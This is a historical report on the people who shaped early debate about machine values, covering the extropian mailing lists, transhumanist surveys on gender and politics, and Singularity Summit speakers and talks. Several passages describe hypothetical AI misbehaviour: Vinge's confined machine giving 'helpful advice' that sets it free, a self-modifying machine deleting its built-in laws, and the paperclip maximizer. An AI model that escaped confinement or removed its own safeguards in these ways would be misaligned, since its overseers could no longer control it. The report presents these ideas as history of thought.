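# Who shaped the early debate about machine values, and what difference their backgrounds made

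## What were the early conversations about machine values, and how can we tell who shaped them?

Machine values are the goals, preferences or moral rules that an artificial system acts on, or should act on. From the early 1990s to about 2017, a fairly small number of people argued about what those values should be and whether anyone could put them into a machine reliably. The machines they were discussing did not exist. They argued on transhumanist mailing lists, at public conferences called the Singularity Summits, on the web forum LessWrong, at a few academic symposia and at two research institutes. By the end of the period, the subject had reached universities and technology companies.

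Researchers now call the central problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people at large want. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The definition doesn't specify which entity, so someone has to choose, and someone has to decide which failures deserve attention first. That is why it is worth asking who took part in the early debate, what they did for a living, and whether their occupations made any difference.

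### What the argument was about

Most of the early debate about machine values began with the forecast of an intelligence explosion. If a machine could improve its own design, each version might build a better successor, and the machine might rapidly become far more capable. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans abruptly change the future. Those who took the forecast seriously came to regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others thought the forecast eccentric. Burden and colleagues quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed two of the best-known believers in the Singularity "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared the belief to the Christian Rapture.

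If the forecast is right, what goals should such a machine have? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, used the term Friendly AI from about 2000 for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humans. In 2004 he proposed that the machine should carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. The proposal did not specify how much agreement would be enough.

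Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did much to explain why the goal would be hard to specify. Both writers pictured the machine as an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent tries to make that number as large as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, it scores each act by multiplying every outcome's number by the probability that the act would lead to it, then adding up the products. It picks the act with the largest total.

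In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory. An order to make only one million paperclips and then shut down could also be dangerous, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, and the utility function doesn't penalize counting, so the machine has a reason to keep turning the planet into counting equipment.

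An agent like this considers only results, much like a follower of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results. A highly intelligent machine might not have to work this way. Burden and colleagues observe that human beings are intelligent but do not obviously maximise a utility function.

A separate conversation, about less capable machines, took place in machine ethics, the academic field that tries to build ethical principles into machines. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, Mitchell Waldrop introduced the phrase in *AI Magazine* in 1987, though the field took shape only at a symposium in 2005. Its members had little to do with the Friendly AI writers. Researchers in another community, AI ethics, study present harms of computing, such as bias, surveillance and labour conditions, often with social-science methods.

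### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Worry about machine purposes is older than any of these groups. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how people could be sure that a machine too fast for them to interrupt was pursuing the purpose they intended. He started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. Speed mattered most to his argument because people might notice a mistake too late to correct it. A factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant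 who is both clever and obedient, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His remedy was to make certain, before starting such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one its owners really wanted.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken wartime codes with Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and he was in favour of it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) declared that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He treated control as a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

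Vernor Vinge taught computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, then argued that the obvious safeguards would fail. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would, over some years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

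The three forerunners were a mathematician, a statistician and a computer scientist with a second career in fiction. Their backgrounds are weak evidence of a pattern, because later writers singled them out for raising questions those writers shared. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi could just as well be on the list. In 1974 he took up Wiener's point about servants and argued that a safe robot would need an almost infinite knowledge of what is good and bad for people.

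### The venues, 1991 to 2017

Sustained discussion began on the internet, among transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. The extropians were a largely libertarian branch of it, with a magazine from the late 1980s and later an institute and a mailing list. The main venues, with most of the dates from the *Timeline of AI safety*, were these:

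- **1991:** the Extropians mailing list.
- **2000:** the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel to work on Friendly AI.
- **2005:** the Symposium on Machine Ethics, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with Bostrom as director.
- **2006:** the first Singularity Summit.
- **2009:** LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on an earlier blog.
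- **January 2015:** an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI.
- **January 2017:** its successor at Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013 (Burden and colleagues give 2012). Around the same time, the subject found a new audience in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The year 2017 is a reasonable place to stop because the AI company OpenAI received a single grant of $30 million that March, and a subject once debated on mailing lists was becoming a profession.

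### Four kinds of influence

People can shape a debate by speaking or writing in it, by organising it (choosing the speakers, running the forum or hiring the staff), by paying for it, or by setting the terms that everyone else uses. A list of speakers or authors records the first of these and very little of the rest.

Counting the people who attended a conference gives each of them equal weight, however much influence they had. Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur, attended the Puerto Rico conference. Ten days after it closed, CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced that Musk had given $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The Future of Life Institute, the Boston non-profit that organised the conference, ran the grant programme. Open Philanthropy, a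 grant-maker that also contributed money, records that the institute published a document on research priorities alongside its call for proposals. In July the Future of Life Institute (2015) named 37 winning teams out of nearly 300 applicants, to share about $7 million. Musk's money and the institute's document thus helped decide which researchers would work on the subject and what they would study.

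Influence over terms is even harder to trace. Vinge's "Singularity" visibly ended up in the names of an institute and a conference series, but the origin of "alignment" is less clear. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traced it to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, and a newsletter and a forum spread it in 2018. But in another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter who had asked Russell in person reported that he denied coining the name. Both accounts are forum posts written after the fact, and it remains unclear who should get the credit.

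### Rules for counting

Counting even the first kind of influence requires rules. This report defines a person's discipline as their main work at the time and notes degrees separately. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* describes Vinge as a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, and his 1993 paper gives his address as a department of mathematical sciences. He counts as a computer scientist here because that was his main work. Counting by degree alone would leave out Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

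This report takes the gender of named people only from published biographies. Guessing from first names is tolerable for millions of papers but bad for a short list, because one wrong guess among twenty speakers moves the share of women by five percentage points. In *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship*, Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) used a name database on 11.8 million computer science papers and got a gender estimate for only 61.8% of the author entries. The database treats "Matthew" as certainly male but gives "Taylor" a 55% chance of being female, and it does worse on East Asian names in Roman letters. Wang and colleagues therefore work with probabilities and make no claim about any individual.

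Small error rates also distort the count of women more when there are few women. Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2021), in *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem*, checked their algorithm by hand on 1,000 researchers and found it right for 94% of the women and 98% of the men. At those rates, on a mailing list of 980 men and 20 women, the algorithm would identify about 19 of the women and mistake about 20 of the men for women, so the list would appear to have nearly twice as many women as it did.

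Ethnicity comes only from surveys in which people described themselves. Names and photographs are no basis for guessing it.

These rules do not fix the gaps in the sources. A forum's archive records the people who posted but omits those who read for years without posting and then changed career or gave money. Surveys cover only the members who chose to answer, who were probably more committed than the rest. Some lists are missing altogether, and subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions private. A count also cannot establish cause. If a group's topics match its makeup, the reason may be selection (people joined because they already cared about those topics) or influence (the makeup changed which topics the group studied), and a membership list would look the same in either case.

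### Women in computer science as a comparison

If one speaker in ten at a conference was a woman, we can judge whether that was unusual only by comparing it with the share of women in the speakers' fields. Many of the people in these venues came from computing. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022) gives the American degree figures, and Hajibabaei and colleagues give a figure for people who publish on AI.

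| Group | Period | Women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bachelor's degrees in computing | 2000–01 | 12,219 | 44,142 | 27.7% |
| US bachelor's degrees in computing | 2009–10 | 7,179 | 39,593 | 18.1% |
| US doctorates in computing | 2000–01 | 136 | 768 | 17.7% |
| US doctorates in computing | 2009–10 | 349 | 1,599 | 21.8% |
| Authors of AI publications | 2000–2019 | 30,448 | 114,371 | 26.6% |

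Women's share of bachelor's degrees peaked at 37.1% in 1983–84. During the 2000s it fell by about a third, while their share of doctorates rose. Across the academic years 2000–01 to 2009–10, women earned about 23% of the bachelor's degrees and 21% of the doctorates.

The author figure is a less close match. It runs to 2019, well after most of the venues, and it counts anyone whose paper mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning in its title, abstract or keywords, whatever their field. Hajibabaei and colleagues also had to drop authors whose gender the algorithm could not infer.

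If a venue of the 2000s drew mainly on computing and mirrored the field, we would expect a share between a fifth and a quarter. A much lower share would need further explanation. However, computing is the wrong comparison for a meeting of philosophers, and the degree figures cover only the United States, so they may not fit a mailing list or forum with readers in many countries.

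## Who took part in the transhumanist mailing lists and societies?

The Extropians mailing list grew out of a magazine called *Extropy*. Max More, who had studied philosophy and political economy at Oxford, founded the magazine in 1988 after moving to California to begin a doctorate in philosophy. His co-founder was another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. More and Morrow used the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to stand for longer lives, greater human powers, expansion into space and a social order that arises without anyone directing it. The mailing list began in 1991, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

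Messages and replies on a mailing list go to every subscriber, so even a quarrel between two people has an audience. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, wrote that the extropian list and its regional offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers in their first decade. Most extropians had never met another in person, though small groups gathered in California, Boston and Washington, and the Extropy Institute held five conferences between 1994 and 2001.

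Much of the published information about who the transhumanists were comes from James Hughes, a sociologist who had strong views about the list's politics and later ran a rival organisation.

### The regulars

The people who ran the list are easier to identify than those who wrote most of it. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) names Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among "the more thoughtful regulars" of the mid-1990s. This is one participant's opinion of quality, recorded about ten years later. A count of messages might produce quite different names, especially as Bostrom thought the general standard of posting was very uneven.

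The best-known participants had fairly mixed training. Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Hanson had trained in physics and worked on AI before he retrained as an economist. Finney was a programmer who specialised in cryptography. More and Bostrom were philosophers. Natasha Vita-More, who was married to More and became president of the Extropy Institute, was an artist and designer. Hans Moravec, the keynote speaker at the institute's first conference, was a roboticist.

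*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) calls Yudkowsky an "autodidact philosopher". He had attended neither high school nor university. This was not much of a handicap on a mailing list, where nobody needed a degree to post and a professor's message arrived in the same plain text as a twenty-year-old's. A journal or a university department would have been much harder for him to enter, so the venue probably affected who became prominent there.

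In the early 2000s Yudkowsky also had his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the highest level on his scale of how much futurist ideas would startle a newcomer. He put the Singularity at that level. Subscribers were supposed to be past being startled, so they could more or less take the possibility of superhuman machines for granted and argue about the consequences.

The regulars disagreed about what those consequences should be. Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board, dismissed a question about the social effects of intelligent robots by saying that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". In the long run, he cared about whatever remained afterwards. On that view, there is little point in giving machines goals that are good for humans. Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast for superhuman AI, but came to think that its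 goals were the whole problem.

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky were still disagreeing in January 2026, when they met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account of the debate by a writer who openly sides against Yudkowsky. More argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might save them. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill them. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have been the first to come up with Bostrom's paperclip example, so its origin is uncertain, as is that of the word "alignment".

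### An afternoon's argument in January 2002

A thread from 6 January 2002 on the politics of transhumanism gives some idea of how these discussions went. The goals of superhuman machines came up only because Yudkowsky thought Hughes had misdescribed the people working on them.

Hughes posted a link to a draft essay and asked for comments. In the abstract of *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), he wrote that the movement had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and had mostly adopted that culture's libertarian politics. The essay also attacked belief in the Singularity, an idea Hughes thought was rooted in the old religious hope for the end of the world. He thought it suited libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it would arrive without anyone having to organise for it. He expected it to raise up a technical elite "while most likely wiping out everybody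 else".

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, answered Hughes's essay within two hours, quoting it a passage at a time. Hughes had written that extropians generally dismissed the risks of new technology. Yudkowsky first replied that he had probably been the most worried person in an earlier debate on the list about runaway nanotechnology. He then corrected Hughes's definition of the Singularity. The Singularity Institute, where he was a research fellow, used the term to mean whatever followed from greater-than-human intelligence in any form, and nanotechnology mattered to it only as a means to that end.

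In reply to the comparison with religion, Yudkowsky pointed out that the paper Hughes had cited on millenarian movements mentioned the Singularity only in passing and offered no evidence about it. He also argued that telling religious stories about an old wish doesn't make it unachievable. For example, people believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew. He thought anyone who wanted to treat the Singularity as a religious hope first had to show that the technical arguments for it were wrong.

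This is a good reply to half of what Hughes had said, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. But Hughes was also trying to explain why the belief was popular with a particular group of people, and some people may be drawn to a well-supported belief for reasons other than the evidence.

Yudkowsky answered Hughes on organising with a question: "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He referred Hughes to three sources on the fate of everybody else: the institute's literature, the moral content proposed in his own document *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussions on SL4. He wrote that people who hoped to save only themselves were rare and that Singularity groups soon pushed them to the margins. He added that the Singularity was not a libertarian cause, since its supporters included progressives such as the Australian science fiction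 writer Damien Broderick.

Vita-More (2002) replied within two hours, objecting to the description "white, male, affluent, American". She named seven people who had shaped the movement, including FM-2030, a Belgian-born futurist of Iranian background, and More, who was British and, she noted, not affluent. Two of the seven, including Vita-More herself, were women.

Neither Hughes nor Yudkowsky asked whether a machine could safely be given any goals at all, or whose idea of a good outcome *Creating Friendly AI* should contain. Hughes, a sociologist, wanted to know who would gain and who would lose. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wanted to know whether the project was feasible and what his critics had against the technical case. Hughes's politics would explain his question at least as well as his training does, because he had been a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since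 1980.

Hughes seems to have revised his text in response to the thread. He had traced the roots of the Singularity idea to religious longing, but in the March 2002 version he attributes only part of its popularity to that longing. He also grants that its supporters, unlike other millenarians, argue from measurable trends. He kept the claim that the idea requires no specific collective action.

### What the members told surveys

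Hughes also had results from a poll of the Extropians list that February and March. More than 80% of respondents were men, and more than half were under 30. Vita-More's seven names don't contradict this, because she was listing the movement's leading figures and forerunners, while the poll covered its ordinary participants. Hughes also reported that few women took part and that some had left the list, complaining of an "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". If that is right, the way people argued affected who stayed. But the report is second-hand, and Hughes doesn't say how many women left.

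Vita-More was on firmer ground about nationality. The evidence comes from the World Transhumanist Association, or WTA, a broader society that Bostrom founded in 1998 with David Pearce, a British utilitarian writer. It had about 1,500 people signed up as basic members in 2002 and about 5,000 members in 2007. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports on the first two surveys of its membership, which together drew more than 1,100 responses. About 45% came from the United States, roughly the same share as in the membership. (He dates the first survey to 2004 here and to 2003 elsewhere.)

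Most respondents to the 2005 survey held views that bear on machine values, although they were not asked what goals a machine should have. About 81% said their ethics covered the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and 78% would consider having their minds uploaded to a computer if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person. They were thinking of machines as possible persons with interests of their own, whereas the Friendly AI writers worried mainly that a machine could be a powerful agent that might kill everyone.

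The WTA published its third survey in January 2008. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports that 90% of respondents were men. Reynolds, a critic writing for a blog on the politics of biotechnology, was more struck that almost a third expected new technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He took this to mean that many members were promoting technologies they thought would be disastrous. But "cataclysmic" can mean violent or merely sweeping, and we don't know how the respondents read it. Neither Reynolds nor Hughes gives the number of respondents.

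The method of the 2012 Terasem survey is much better documented, but it was not good. The Terasem Movement, a transhumanist non-profit, paid for the 49-question survey, which was online from 10 to 18 July and drew 818 responses. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, explains where the respondents came from. Two well-connected transhumanists told their thousands of social media followers about the survey, a sympathetic website featured it, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Pellissier was managing director, announced it. The editor of another site declined to link to it because of concerns about privacy and method.

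Among those who answered, 90.1% were men and 85.4% described themselves as white, while 10.0% chose multiple races, 3.3% Asian and 1.0% Black. About 55% were under 30. The sample of 818 people was far from random, so the share of men is less certain than the margin of about two percentage points that a random sample would give, and a different set of followers might have produced a different result. Still, the WTA and Terasem surveys reached people in different ways and men made up about 90% of respondents in both, so there is no doubt that men were a large majority.

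In *My Favorite H+ Philosophers*, Pellissier (2012) reports that 37.9% of the respondents worked in maths, science or computing. His fuller report gives a slightly higher total of 38.3%, with 27.8% in computing and mathematics and 10.5% in the life, physical and social sciences. A further 13.0% worked in arts, design, entertainment or sport.

The predominance of men in computing does not explain why so few transhumanists were women. A group drawn entirely from computing would have been between a fifth and a quarter female, but only 9.9% of the Terasem respondents were women, and nearly three quarters of all respondents worked in other fields. If women had made up 22% of those in computing and mathematics and half of everybody else, the whole group would have been about 42% female. Something about transhumanism itself, or about the places where transhumanists met, must account for most of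 the gap.

This evidence is only a limited guide to the people who argued over machine goals. Three quarters of the Terasem respondents were "very much" interested in AI, but that does not mean they wrote about what goals it should have. Most of them also did not share the fears of people who wrote on that subject. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, and only 3.7% chose human extinction.

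The debaters were also too few to affect the survey results much. Suppose that fifty members of the WTA took a serious part in the debate about AI, which is a generous estimate. They would have made up 1% of the membership in 2007, so the share of women in the whole society would have differed by only one percentage point between all fifty being women and none of them being women. The surveys describe the membership the debaters came from, but we have to go back to names and biographies to learn about the debaters themselves.

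### Libertarians and democrats

Participants disagreed about politics. More and Morrow's magazine covered libertarianism from its first issue, and in 1991 it published essays on privately produced law and on social order without central direction. Libertarian extropians wanted the government not to interfere, because they saw the state as a threat to their plans for transforming themselves and blamed regulation for the slow progress of medicine.

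Max More softened his libertarianism in 2000, when he replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society" and argued that extropians could accept several kinds of liberal government. His subscribers changed more slowly, and in the 2002 poll of the list, 56% still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

Bostrom and Pearce intended the WTA for transhumanists of all political views and hoped to make the subject academically respectable. In *The Next Digital Divide*, Ford (2005) instead credits a group of left-wing transhumanists, including Hughes, with founding the association. Bostrom's account is more reliable, since he was one of the founders and Hughes's own history also credits him. The association's early documents did leave room for the left, however. Its declaration warned that advanced technology might cause a disaster and called for a social order able to carry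 out responsible decisions. Its FAQ acknowledged that a society unhappy with the inequalities caused by enhancement might raise taxes and provide enhancements for free.

James Hughes had a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago, taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. In a 2004 interview appended to Ford's article, he set out what he called democratic transhumanism. He argued that governments should pay for research that drug companies found too risky, test new treatments for safety and subsidise them for people who couldn't afford them. He thought libertarian individualism was self-defeating even for someone who cared only about becoming smarter, because a person who took a pill to improve their mind would still need good schools, a free press and a regulator to make sure the pill didn't cause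 dementia in five years.

A reader who commented on the interview made the libertarian objection that early technologies are full of faults, and that nobody will find out how to make them safe if the law doesn't let pioneers take risks with their own bodies. The two sides did agree about their opponents. In *Trans-Human Expressway*, a reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason called Hughes's book on the subject "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded", but also expected the main political divide of the century to be between transhumanists and those who wanted to restrain biotechnology.

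The first two membership surveys indicate how large the two wings were. Hughes (2006) reported the results in *Politics of the WTA* while defending the association against the charge that it was socialist. The groupings here follow his.

| Political view of WTA respondents | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including European liberals and anarcho-capitalists | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, including left anarchists | 14% | 17% |
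| Progressives, including greens and social democrats | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Supporters of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Libertarians were thus a minority in the WTA at about the time they were a majority on the Extropians list. The word "transhumanist" covered both groups, so a reader who knew only one of them would have had a misleading idea of the movement.

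In 2012 Hughes wrote that the left had outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one in the three WTA surveys, but his own table shows a smaller lead in the first two. Socialists and progressives together made up 35% of respondents in 2003 and 38% in 2005, while libertarians and conservatives together made up 27% and 24%, so the ratios were about 1.3 and 1.6 to one.

Hughes saw a close connection between the split and the debate about machine values. If superhuman AI is inevitable and governments are too slow and stupid to deal with it, only the few programmers who write the first machine's goals can affect the outcome. Someone who already distrusts government will find this easy to accept, but people who think, as Hughes did, that dangerous technologies call for public oversight will object that nobody elected the programmers. Hughes also saw a struggle for control behind the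 argument. By his account, libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned together in 2009 to take over the WTA's board and pushed out the left. He was a leader of the side that lost, so his account may be biased.

Other evidence suggests the connection is looser. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, published by IEET, the institute that Hughes and Bostrom founded, reports a survey in which 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. It attributes this to the revolutionary left's long attraction to the idea of a sudden break that brings in a new social order.

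## Who spoke at the Singularity Summits, and what did they speak about?

The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit in May 2006, taking its subject from the mailing lists to a large auditorium at Stanford University. The conference ran every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York, and was probably where most outsiders first heard the argument about machine goals.

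The page *Singularity Summit* by MIRI, the organiser, names the institute, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as founders. Kurzweil was an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which had popularised the idea. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and ran a hedge fund. *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) reproduces a press release that lists Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, as a founder in place of the institute. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, an announcement to the SL4 list, Emerson (2007) complained that only a few scientists knew about "the central issues" and gave this as the reason for creating the Summit.

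The first Summit was free to attend. It cost $110,000 to hold, according to a comment under *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). In that notice, Yudkowsky conceded that the Summits had succeeded with the media but not yet as fundraisers. Tickets cost $50 in 2007. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, Myers reported for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence* (2009).

### The audience

Kurzweil's publicist counted more than 1,800 filled seats at Stanford and another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Attendance estimates for 2007 range from about 600, in Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), to about 1,000, in Omohundro's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). The higher figure is probably closer, because ticket sales raised about $50,000 that year, which at $50 each would mean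 about 1,000 tickets. The 2008 Summit had room for only 500 people, and reports put attendance in 2009 at between 800 and 900.

Nobody surveyed these audiences, so what we know about them comes from journalists' impressions. A writer for National Review estimated that the 2009 audience was more than 95% male. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 Summit, describes the typical attendee as a white man between 20 and 40 with some technical background. Myers had lunch in 2009 with two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

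### The speakers

The people on stage are better documented. The table draws on two lists of talks, MIRI's page and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* on LessWrong. It also uses the 2009 programme from *Singularity Summit 2009*, a collection edited by Andy Ross. Each named person counts once per year, even if they only gave an introduction, conducted an interview or sat on a panel. The table omits moderators mentioned only in press reports and the unnamed "other Thiel Fellows" of 2012.

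| Year | Speakers | Women | AI and computing | Brain and life sciences | Business | Philosophy | Economics | Writing and media | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2007 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2008 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 28 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2010 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
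| 2011 | 25 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2012 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **142** | **14** | **53** | **25** | **10** | **5** | **5** | **16** | **28** |

A speaker's field is again their main work at the time, so Vinge, who had given up teaching by 2008, counts as a writer. People who ran technology companies count under that technology, and psychologists count with the brain scientists. "Other" is mostly physicists, nanotechnology researchers, professional futurists and the staff of non-profits. Perhaps a dozen people could reasonably go in a different column, but moving them would not change the overall pattern. The figures for women don't depend on these choices.

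From 2006 to 2011, women made 9 of the 124 appearances, or 7%. The shortage of women in computing cannot explain so low a figure. A share between a fifth and a quarter would have meant ten to twelve women among the 48 appearances in the AI and computing column, but there were only two, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. Part of the gap may be due to seniority, because conferences tend to invite established people and the degree figures describe new graduates. But The New Atlantis (2010) reported "many women speakers" at a transhumanist conference at Harvard and contrasted this with the single one at the previous Singularity Summit. Some women were evidently willing to speak at such events, so the organisers' choices and contacts probably mattered too. In 2012 the share rose to 5 out of 18, but one year with so few speakers is not enough to establish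 a trend.

Kurzweil appeared at the Summits every year, Yudkowsky in five years, and Thiel and the AI developer Ben Goertzel in four each. Those four men made 20 appearances, more than all the women combined. Philosophers made only five, one each by Max More, Nick Bostrom, Wendell Wallach, David Chalmers and Stuart Armstrong, even though the conference's organiser existed to work out what would be good for humanity.

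### How many talks were about what machines should want?

Leaving aside introductions, interviews, panels, debates and question sessions, the lists contain 127 talks. Judging by titles, announcements and press reports, eight of them had the goals of machines as their main subject:

- **2006:** Yudkowsky, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion"
- **2007:** J. Storrs Hall, "Asimov's Laws of Robotics – Revised"
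- **2007:** Steve Omohundro, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence"
- **2007:** Yudkowsky, "The Challenge of Friendly AI"
- **2009:** Salamon, "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion"
- **2010:** David Hanson, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I."
- **2011:** Yudkowsky, "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence"
- **2012:** Luke Muehlhauser, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril"

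That is about one talk in sixteen. A generous count would include nine more that touched on the subject, such as Bostrom's on existential risk and Goertzel's on "beneficial" AI, raising the share to about one in seven. About fifteen talks dealt with brains and how to copy, repair or improve them, and eleven with ageing, medicine or personal genomics. Finance and economic growth got about five talks and a panel on venture capital, slightly less than machine goals got. Most of the rest were forecasts or descriptions of robots and software that the speakers were building.

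Five of the eight speakers' slots went to the Singularity Institute's staff: three to Yudkowsky and one each to Salamon and Muehlhauser. Omohundro sat on its advisory board. The institute brought roboticists, neuroscientists and investors to its summits, but it had to supply most of the talks on its central question itself. The August 2008 announcement listed Yudkowsky as a speaker, but neither talk list includes him, and no other talk that year was mainly about machine goals.

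One reason may be that Kurzweil, the star speaker, had an answer that made the question seem less urgent. In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools. The first, which he traced to Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens after greater intelligence arrives. The second, Kurzweil's, extrapolates from the steady exponential growth of information technology. The third follows Good in expecting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought the schools could support one another, but they differ in how much depends on the first machine's goals, and on the third view nearly everything does. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and had written that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us".

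Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, quoted that line three days before the first Summit and objected that the values of some people have caused a great deal of misery for others. If a few people became far more intelligent than everyone else and kept their competitive instincts, most of the population might not want to live in the resulting society. Merging with the machines would not settle whose values the merged beings had.

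### Rules, consciences and ancient Greeks

The fullest discussion of the question was in 2007. Hall, a nanotechnology researcher with a new book on machine conscience, started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Hall argued that no fixed law can govern circumstances its writers didn't foresee, and compared writing such laws to asking Hammurabi, the Babylonian lawgiver, to legislate for the accounting fraud at Enron. A machine able to rewrite its own program could also delete the laws. Hall wanted builders to give machines something like a conscience and develop it roughly as parents do in a child.

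Hall still offered some laws of his own, which Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) lists. A robot should understand as much as possible, make its program public, appreciate economics and live up to a slightly expanded version of the Boy Scout Law. The law about understanding relies on Socrates' view that the only evil is ignorance. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a counterexample, since learning more would only make it better at producing paperclips. The law about making the program public is more promising. Hall's friend Robin Hanson had remarked that people already live alongside superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and Hall thought that outside audits helped keep them in check. The comparison is helpful only if inspectors can understand the robot's program. Accountants can understand a company's books because people designed bookkeeping to be understood, but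 a program that had rewritten itself many times might be much harder to follow.

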